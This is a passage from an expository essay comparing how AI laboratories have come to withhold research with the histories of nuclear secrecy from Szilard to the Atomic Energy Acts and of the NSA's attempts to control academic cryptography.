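Here d is the length of the lists, and the division makes the weights add up to one. The model then multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds up the results. In "the bank raised its interest rate", the word "bank" can take most of its new meaning from "interest". Chips that do many multiplications at once are well suited to this. Google's largest version trained for three and a half days on eight such chips and beat every earlier system on a standard test of English-to-German translation. The authors also published their code.

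OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, used the design in June 2018 for its first GPT model. It trained a transformer to predict the next word in thousands of books and then adapted it to other tasks. Google's researchers read that paper and responded in October with BERT, which learns from the words on both sides of a gap. They made one version of BERT the same size as GPT so that readers could compare the two. A year later Google was using BERT to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Google's paper had led to outside research, which Google then used to improve its main product, much as IBM had done with superconductors.

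OpenAI kept making its models larger, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT. Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business, according to Fortune (2026). By the following summer, all eight authors had left Google, and several had founded AI companies. Fortune also reports that OpenAI declared its own code red in late 2025 in response to Google's Gemini 3 model, but that by August 2026 Google had again fallen behind the leading American models.

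"Attention Is All You Need", which Google published in 2017, is the standard example of a company giving away too much, but the case is not clear-cut. Researchers in Montreal had published the idea of attention in 2014, and somebody else might well have found the rest. Google also had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 and chose not to release it widely, so its caution about products may have hurt it more than its openness about research. Secrecy would probably have delayed competitors by only a year or two, but that would have been valuable in a business where the first popular product gained hundreds of millions of users.

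### What changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion learned numbers), its number of layers and its mixture of training data. The GPT-4 report, published in March 2023, is about 100 pages long but gives none of these details. It describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained on public and licensed data to predict the next word, then refined using human ratings. Most of the rest covers test results and safety. OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the architecture, hardware, computing power, data and training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

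Google DeepMind also tightened its publication rules. In 2022 it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, behind only Meta and the rest of Google, according to figures in Sifted. In April 2025 the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists and described stricter vetting there, as The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) noted. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

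Meta seemed at first to be opening up while its rivals withheld more. It released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, calls it the first open model to approach the frontier. A year later Mark Zuckerberg published a long defence of open weights. He argued that Meta, unlike its closed rivals, didn't make its money by selling access to models, and that it would benefit if the whole industry built its tools around Llama. Meta had followed the same strategy with PyTorch. By July 2025 he was writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and LeCun left the company at the end of that year. Meta hasn't stopped releasing weights altogether. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists its newer Muse family next to Llama among models whose weights people can download.

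*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly study led from Stanford, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and monitoring. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed least about training data and training computation. Stanford HAI reported that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

Some of that drop comes from changes to the study. The 2025 edition used new questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages measure somewhat different things. The average in the first edition, in 2023, was 37, so it would be fairer to say that disclosure improved briefly in 2024 and the gain didn't last. Stanford HAI also notes that transparency depends mostly on each company's priorities, since the industry as a whole gives companies little reason either to disclose information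 or to withhold it.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that competition was a more important reason than safety for the secrecy about GPT-4, although he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years.

Companies withhold research both to protect their business and to prevent misuse, and looking at who could use a piece of information helps to separate the two reasons. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Knowing how many layers it had would not help a criminal, but it could save a competitor with a data centre months of experiments. The list of training data is also of little use to a criminal, but it would interest a rival or an author considering a copyright lawsuit. Misuse is a serious reason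 to keep the weights private, because a criminal who had them could strip out the model's safeguards, but the weights are also the product the company sells.

A better safety argument for keeping methods secret is that if every laboratory publishes its best ideas, all of them build more powerful models sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control them. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave this reason in 2023 for generally not publishing research that makes models more capable, but it publishes a lot of research on safety and on how models work inside. A company that believed the argument would do roughly this, but so might one that cared only about money, since safety papers attract staff and improve its reputation without giving rivals a better model.

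DeepMind's six-month wait suits a company that wants a head start on its competitors. It can also serve safety if somebody uses the time to repair a flaw, but a method that is dangerous to publish is usually still dangerous six months later. DeepMind also reportedly held back papers that showed Google's models performing badly, as well as some that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Security might justify delaying a paper about OpenAI's weaknesses, but it's hard to see how it would justify hiding poor results from Google's own model.

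Zuckerberg gave both reasons on the same day in July 2025. He wrote about new safety concerns in a letter, and told investors that he also wondered whether releasing very large models would mainly help competitors.

Companies also have less need to let researchers publish in order to hire them. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If scientists will accept less money to publish, presumably some will give up publishing for more money, which these companies can afford. Researchers also no longer need papers to impress an employer who already knows who built the best models.

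### Publishing discoveries but not methods

Laboratories still freely publish what a model has found, even when they withhold details of how it was found. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the general method that had been the best since 1969. DeepMind posted the results for anyone to check and described the system in a paper, but withheld the code. In July 2025 OpenAI released an experimental model's full solutions to five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It said little more about the training than that it had found new ways to use reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and to let a model think for longer.

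A mathematical result has to be public before anyone will believe it, and it advertises the model without helping a rival to build one. A rival would like to know the method behind it. DeepMind did eventually publish the method of AlphaProof, another mathematical system, in *Nature* in November 2025, sixteen months after announcing the results.

Laboratories also publish some methods for building AI. In November 2025, for example, Google researchers openly published Nested Learning, a new approach to helping models learn without forgetting what they already know. Such cases suggest that laboratories release discoveries more readily than methods, but still publish methods that are some way from their best products.

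### Open weights from China

While the American laboratories became more secretive, Chinese companies took over the release of strong open-weight models. In Lambert's timeline of the most important ones, every release between January 2025 and July 2026 comes from a Chinese company except OpenAI's gpt-oss (August 2025).

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, also showed how quickly a competitor can rediscover a secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI didn't explain the training and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did much the same thing, along with its weights and a paper that explained the method. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program scores them. The score of each answer counts only in comparison with the others:

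advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four answers out of sixteen are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives about 1.7 for right answers and −0.6 for wrong ones. Training then makes the model more likely to produce reasoning like that in the right answers. OpenAI said soon afterwards that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' output. This is a looser form of the distillation that Hinton's team had written about at Google.

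DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead when technology moves this fast, and that publishing helps to attract good people. LeCun could have given the same reasons in 2013. Chinese companies have another incentive to release their models' weights, because many foreign customers don't want to send their data to servers in China. Open weights let those customers run the models on their own machines.

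In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated how long the closed companies' lead lasts. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on an index of many tests, and counted the days between the two releases.

| Model | Company | Weights released | Days behind at release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
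| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, so Raschka puts the gap at about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. These figures leave out models that laboratories use internally, which Raschka points out may have reached the same scores earlier.

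Other estimates of the gap are longer. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or by accident, so the three-month estimate probably understates the gap.

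The Chinese companies are not fully open either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. The companies are also free to stop releasing weights. If Moonshot or DeepSeek came to depend on selling access to its best model, it would have the same reason as OpenAI to withhold the weights.

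## How did nuclear physics become secret?

Secrecy in nuclear physics began with a physicist. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, began asking his colleagues not to publish. In 1946 Congress made almost everything about atomic energy secret by law, so American nuclear physicists could no longer choose to publish, as an AI company still can after keeping a method secret.

### Szilard's campaign

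Szilard had been looking for a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. A neutron that breaks up one atomic nucleus might free two or more neutrons, which could break up further nuclei. If k is the average number of neutrons from each broken nucleus that go on to break another, then

nuclei broken in generation n = kⁿ

If each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average (k below 1), the reaction dies out. If each causes two (k = 2), about 80 generations would use up a kilogram of uranium, which in a bomb would take about a millionth of a second. Much therefore depended on how many neutrons a nucleus releases when it splits.

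Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs Szilard's campaign for secrecy from letters, cables and interviews. In Britain, Szilard patented the idea of a chain reaction and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists suspected him of wanting money from the patent. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

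In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons split uranium, a process called fission. Leo Szilard heard the news in New York in January and took his worries to Enrico Fermi, who had just fled Fascist Italy and was working at Columbia University. Fermi's answer to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that a cautious scientist should play down the possibility, while Szilard thought caution meant assuming it would work.

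On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that fission might make bombs possible, and said he would cable if physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, and mentioned his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot's group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

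The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They finished their papers on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to delay publication. Fermi believed that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

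At the end of March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists backed the plan, and a competing group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr agreed to it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

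Joliot's group replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that the report concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron. Joliot cabled back that he would publish. On 22 April *Nature* printed his group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and there was no longer any point in other laboratories withholding their results. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany two groups of scientists wrote to ministries in Berlin.

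### Why silence failed in 1939 and worked in 1940

The French had ordinary reasons for refusing. They believed in the international fellowship of scientists and expected nuclear power stations long before nuclear bombs. They might not get the money to develop nuclear power if another group published first. They also could hardly believe that everyone would keep to the agreement, which had reached them from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. And according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), it was already common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer.

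When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to help restrict publication, and suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publishing. The committee did nothing. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

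Szilard had already withheld his own long paper on reactor design in February. That spring he persuaded Fermi's student Herbert Anderson to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He also asked Fermi not to publish a measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs. Fermi lost his temper, but gave way when George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238, the common form of the metal, would turn into a new element in a reactor, and that this element could undergo fission. Turner agreed to delay publication. The element was plutonium, later the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb.

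But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of Turner's process without connecting it to fission. British scientists were furious that the letter had been published.

By then Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had found a better way to keep fission research secret. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and wrote to journal editors as a member of one of its committees. When an editor received a paper on fission, Breit's committee circulated it among its members by mail. They released the harmless papers and showed the others only to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication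 on fission, without any government order.

Physicists accepted Breit's plan largely because of the war. The French army was collapsing as he wrote his letters, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told him that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. But Breit's plan was also better designed than Szilard's. Szilard's 1939 plan required laboratories in several countries to trust one another, while under Breit's 1940 plan the journal editors had all agreed to take part, so a physicist who wanted to break ranks had to find a journal willing to print the paper. Breit also promised that withheld papers would keep their original date, which protected authors against being scooped. Americans risked less by withholding their work because the Europeans had already stopped publishing theirs.

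### From volunteers to the army

The government took over in stages. In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons. The committee soon adopted compartmentalisation, the rule that people may know only what they need for their own task. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* suggests that the scientists imposed this rule on themselves to convince the armed services that they could keep secrets. In June 1942 the army took charge of work on the bomb, which became the Manhattan Project. The project's commander, General Leslie Groves, enforced the rule strictly.

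By one estimate, the project employed about 485,000 people. According to *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), Alex Wellerstein, whose book *Restricted Data* is the main history of American nuclear secrecy, guesses that perhaps 1% of them knew they were working on an atomic weapon. But Groves let senior scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work across departments, because Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, told him they could make no progress otherwise.

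Szilard himself came to hate compartmentalisation. He told the Senate in December 1945 that it had kept Americans from realising in 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235, the rare form that fissions easily, for a bomb. British scientists, who could talk to one another, worked this out and told the Americans in 1941. Szilard thought that without the delay, the United States would have had a bomb before the invasion of Europe. He was not a neutral witness, but *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* also concludes that secrecy probably delayed the work significantly, partly because Breit was too guarded about research on fast neutrons.

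### What the missing papers gave away

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had vanished from foreign journals. He concluded that the Americans and British were secretly building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. Flerov had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, so he knew which specialists should have been publishing.

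The story is true, but people sometimes overstate its importance. Soviet scientists had the idea of a bomb before Flerov wrote. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* proposed military work on atomic energy, relying mostly on papers published abroad. Soviet spies also reported on the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, and *Bomb geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg) attributes the Kremlin's new interest to those reports. Flerov's inference probably strengthened a case that others were already making. Even so, an expert can learn almost as much from a sudden halt in publication as from a paper.

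### Did the withheld graphite measurement mislead Germany?

The best-known claim that this censorship worked concerns carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The Americans used graphite, a form of carbon. The Germans rejected it in favour of heavy water, which was very scarce. In 1976 Weart suggested that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war, because Walther Bothe in Heidelberg had wrongly found that carbon absorbs too many neutrons.

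Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, checked this against the wartime reports. Both sides measured L, a typical distance that neutrons travel through graphite before something absorbs them, and calculated

absorption = 1 ÷ (3 × N² × scattering × L²)

Here N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, and scattering is how readily carbon deflects neutrons. Absorption and scattering are expressed as areas, as if each nucleus were a target. Both sides used a scattering value that was about a fifth too low, so they overestimated absorption. With the modern value, the absorption of Bothe's graphite drops from 9.2 to 7.7 millibarns. The best American graphite of 1942 comes to 4.1, and pure carbon would come to 3.2.

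Boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons strongly, caused most of the difference. Bothe burned some graphite and tested the ash, but much of the boron escaped during the burning. Fermi did the same test that month, January 1941, and couldn't explain the missing boron either. Fermi's secret figure of 3.0, from the previous spring, was close to the true value, but Park and colleagues think he reached it through experimental errors. His side measured again in 1942 and got 4.9.

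German officials did learn about the boron in the carbon. Wilhelm Hanle found it in April 1941, and in a February 1942 review the army mentioned it but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans managed it because a Pennsylvania oil company happened to produce unusually clean petroleum coke and the project could claim the highest priority in war production, while Germany didn't have enough coke for its steelworks.

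*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) also defends Bothe's measurement, but it dates the army's choice of heavy water to May 1940, whereas Park and colleagues date the rejection of graphite to February 1942. Fermi's number might have encouraged the Germans to search longer for pure carbon, especially as Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, had predicted the same value, but it would not have given them clean coke. Secrecy about graphite therefore probably did not prevent Germany from building a reactor.

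The censors missed the McMillan and Abelson letter, which German physicists read in 1940. They could have worked out from it that a reactor would produce a new bomb material, but Popp and colleagues find that the letter had no effect on the German project. That project spent about 10 million marks during the whole war, while the Manhattan Project cost $2 billion.

### The Atomic Energy Acts

Many scientists who had accepted secrecy in wartime wanted it to end with the war. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how former Manhattan Project scientists founded what became the Federation of American Scientists and argued that there was "no secret to be kept". They said that Soviet physicists could discover the same facts, and that secrecy would slow American science while delaying the Soviets only briefly. Bohr and Oppenheimer thought secrecy went against the ideals of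 science. Even Teller, who wanted bigger bombs, had doubts about secrecy because he thought it held back weapons research.

The government itself had released a great deal of information. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it published the Smyth Report, a technical history of the Manhattan Project, partly to show scientists what they could safely discuss. Shapin notes that the report sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946 and that Soviet scientists read it eagerly in translation.

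Congress considered a compromise in Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, which left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information", but nobody could say how to separate the two. News of Soviet spying broke early in 1946, during the debate, and the final Act restricted both. One clause defined Restricted Data as all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power from it. Sharing such data in order to harm the United States could bring life in prison or the death penalty. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that about three people probably wrote the clause.

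By 1954 the government wanted American companies to build nuclear power stations and sell them to allies, but the companies couldn't do so without learning how reactors worked. Congress therefore replaced the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which had restricted that information.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons information covered | Manufacture and use | Design, manufacture and use |
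| When officials may declassify | If publication would not harm "the common defense and security" | If publication carries no "undue risk" to them |
| Company access | Mostly for defence work | Also for civilian uses, under permits from 1955 |

The new Act made nuclear information secret as soon as it was created but ordered officials to review it continuously, and they released much of what was known about reactors. They came to regret some of these releases after India's nuclear test in 1974. In the early 1980s Congress let the Energy Department restrict certain weapons information that had already been declassified. The largest release came after 1993 under Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary. *How nuclear information has been hidden* (Harris, 2021) reports that her department declassified more than it and its predecessors had in their entire history. The files included records of experiments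 in the 1940s in which American scientists injected terminally ill patients with plutonium without their consent. Officials had kept these experiments secret mainly to avoid embarrassment.

### Private work and the *Progressive* case

Restricted Data is secret no matter who produces it, so a physicist with no clearance and no government money can create it at home. The Act doesn't forbid this, but it forbids sharing the data with anyone who isn't authorized to receive it, and in principle the physicist might not be allowed to keep the notes.

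Nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania ran into the problem before the Act passed. None had worked on the bomb. In autumn 1945 they used the Smyth Report and pre-war journals to work out how it functioned, partly to show that any competent physicist could. Their draft textbook described implosion, which sets off a bomb by compressing its core. The Nagasaki bomb had used this method, which was still secret.

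They sent the manuscript to the War Department. Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, advised the department not to comment, because asking for a particular cut would confirm that the passage was right. Groves insisted on removing the section anyway, and the authors gave in. The book appeared in late 1948, when hardly anybody cared anymore. The Soviet Union had already mastered implosion by the time the US government declassified it in 1951 so that prosecutors could use it in the espionage trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

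Nearly everyone else officials approached also complied. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it, at the Atomic Energy Commission's request. In 2001 the energy secretary classified parts of a privately developed laser method for enriching uranium as Restricted Data.

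In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, an anti-nuclear activist, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Energy Department declared the article Restricted Data and sued when the magazine refused to withhold it. Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* notes that a federal district court issued a preliminary injunction against publication because publishing the article would harm the national interest. The magazine appealed, and the appeal judges doubted that something Morland had derived from readily available information could be a secret. Essentially the same information then appeared elsewhere, and the government dropped the case before the judges could rule.

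No higher court has decided whether the government can permanently silence a private person under the Act. Wellerstein thinks the case exposed how weak the doctrine's legal foundations were. That seems fair, although the government did win the initial ruling, which it usually doesn't when it tries to stop an article. In practice, the doctrine has depended heavily on voluntary cooperation. The Act is still in force, and whether Congress could write a similar one for AI is a separate legal question.

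### Why secrecy was workable

At the start, only a few people had to agree to secrecy. In early 1939 only the groups in Paris and New York were doing the crucial neutron experiment, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office. Once the war made people seriously fear a German bomb, the members of Breit's committee could also judge a paper by whether it would help someone build one. There was no nuclear industry in 1940 for secrecy to hold back, so they didn't have to weigh dozens of possible misuses against dozens of civilian uses.

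The materials were harder to get than the ideas. To make enough uranium-235 for the Hiroshima bomb, the Manhattan Project built huge factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which by the end of the war used almost 1% of the electricity generated in the United States. Someone who learned how to build the bomb still needed ore and a factory, and both are difficult to hide, so a 1946 U.S. government report proposed controlling uranium internationally instead of trying to control knowledge.

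The US government was also the only customer, and after the war it owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country, so most people who wanted to work on it had to accept the government's rules. Secrecy became harder to manage once companies and foreign governments wanted reactors too. Shapin counts 17 nuclear power plants in four countries in 1960 and 253 in 22 countries by 1980. Centrifuges were a particular problem because the same machine can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. While the American companies obeyed the request to stop working on centrifuges, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands developed them together.

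Although people obeyed the rules, other countries still got the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Wellerstein doubts that secrecy made much difference and thinks that treaties, diplomacy and export controls on hard-to-make parts mattered more. He concedes that secrecy might have slowed some countries and given diplomats more time, although this is difficult to prove. He told D'Agostino that written information is rarely enough to build a technology like this, which also takes practical skill and a huge industrial effort. He contrasted it with a computer virus, where the written code is already the finished weapon.

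## Why did academic cryptography stay out of government control?

Unlike a nuclear weapon, an encryption program can be made without ore or a factory, so the US government arguably had more reason to censor cryptographers than physicists. It tried for more than twenty years, using patent law, research grants, export licences and personal appeals. This slowed the sale of strong encryption products, but the government never gained control over what academics could publish.

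### Public keys and the NSA's fears

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, a secret number that both scrambled and unscrambled the text. Public-key cryptography uses two keys instead. Anyone may know the first, which locks a message, but only the recipient has the second, which unlocks it. In RSA, the best-known system, the recipient multiplies two prime numbers to get n, and publishes n along with another number, e. The sender writes the message as a number m and computes

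c = mᵉ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The recipient gets the message back with a private number d:

m = cᵈ mod n

With the primes 3 and 11, n is 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 will work. Encrypting the message 4 gives 31, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 33. Decrypting 31 gives 4 again, the remainder when 31⁷ is divided by 33. Anyone who can split n into its two primes can work out d. Splitting 33 is easy, but in 1977 nobody knew a practical way to split a number well over a hundred digits long.

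Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public keys in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed with RSA in 1977 and offered to mail their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. They got 7,000 requests, according to an article in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

Researchers at Britain's GCHQ had discovered public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman. James Ellis worked out in 1969 that it was possible. Clifford Cocks found what is essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon afterwards found the method that Diffie and Hellman would publish. GCHQ made little use of the discovery, partly because the calculations were too slow for the machines of the day, and revealed it only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Secrecy had kept the idea from the public for about seven years, until outsiders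 discovered it independently.

*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) lists three fears the NSA had about this open research. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the agency couldn't break. They might learn that their existing ciphers were weak and replace them. And an academic might unknowingly publish a principle that protected American messages. The last fear was worse because American cipher machines stayed in use for decades. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that some dated from shortly after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing new ones to last until 2030.

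### The letter to the engineers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules on exporting weapons. These rules covered technical information about cipher machines as well as the machines themselves, so publishing research or presenting it at a conference could count as exporting it if foreigners read the journal or sat in the audience. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found out where he worked. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

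Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go ahead. Schwartz thought publishing was legal but noted that Meyer, at least, read the law differently. As Hellman remembered it, Schwartz added that Stanford would defend him but couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, had planned to present their own work, but after talking to their families, they stood on stage in October while Hellman spoke for them. The government took no action.

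### Secrecy orders

Cryptographers who applied for patents ran a greater risk. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, patent examiners check every application against lists of sensitive subjects and show any relevant applications to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. Inventors can ask for compensation, but few do. Officials told the House committee that inventors had made only 29 claims against the Defense Department since 1945, while the armed services had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders since 1940.

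Most patent secrecy orders fall on people who already do secret work. In fiscal year 1979 the patent office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the defence agencies and issued 243 orders. In 200 of those cases the applicant had already marked the invention as classified. The other 43 orders might have surprised the applicants. Agencies also keep renewing old orders, so the number in force grows. The Federation of American Scientists (2014) reported 5,520 in force in September 2014, only 97 of them new that year.

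George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, was one of the people surprised. He had invented a cipher device with a government research grant, and a foundation linked to the university had applied for a patent. In April 1978 he received an order, requested by the NSA, that threatened him with prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how the device worked. But his department had already been giving his technical report to anyone who asked for it, and the order required him to name the people he had sent it to. Several students were in his office when he first heard about the order by telephone, so they learned of it too.

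In the same month the patent office, again at the NSA's request, issued a secrecy order to Carl Nicolai and two partners, who had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Newspapers reported both cases. The patent office withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already been published and a middle manager had made the decision. He defended the scrambler order, because his experts had disagreed about the device and he thought the government should choose security when in doubt. From then on, a board of senior staff had to approve any order. By 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force, and six of them covered inventions from the 1930s.

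The NSA seems to have opposed a later secrecy order. Shamir and two colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute, Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat, had found a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. They had already described the method at conferences when the American government imposed a secrecy order on their patent application. Landau (1988) found that the NSA had apparently stepped in to help them get it lifted.

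Inman also pointed out, in defence of the NSA, that Davida could have avoided the problem by publishing in a journal without seeking a patent. But his point shows how little the Act could do about academics who only wanted to publish.

### Grants and voluntary review

In October 1978, in the first press interview by any NSA director, Inman asked academics for a "dialogue" and indicated that he would like broader authority, similar to the government's power over atomic energy information. (The security clearances that the NSA was considering for AI companies' cryptography research in 2026 would be a step in that direction.) In a speech three months later, he acknowledged that he knew of no American law that limited domestic publication of private cryptographic research. He suggested restricting only a small core of critical information, with the burden of proof on the government, review by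 a judge and compensation for anyone who lost money.

By then his bill had failed, or soon would. According to an internal NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, it was "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and President Carter's administration was worried about academic freedom. The Justice Department had also advised the White House in May 1978 that using the arms export rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. Its lawyers thought that review before publication might be lawful if it had precise rules and proper safeguards. Inman disagreed with their reading of the export rules. The public didn't learn of the opinion until a congressional hearing in 1980.

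The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. In 1977 two of its officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. The NSF's lawyers had already looked for such a rule and found none. The NSF agreed to let the NSA comment on proposals but refused to accept secret objections. In August 1980 an official told Adleman that the NSF wouldn't pay for parts of his project, and Inman telephoned the next day to offer NSA money instead. Adleman turned it down because he feared the agency would classify his results. The NSF gave him a grant that December, on condition that he let the government review any potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days before he published them.

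According to the NSA's own history, the agency missed an opportunity when its reviewers approved the earlier grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. They approved it because the proposal was too general for them to see where it would lead.

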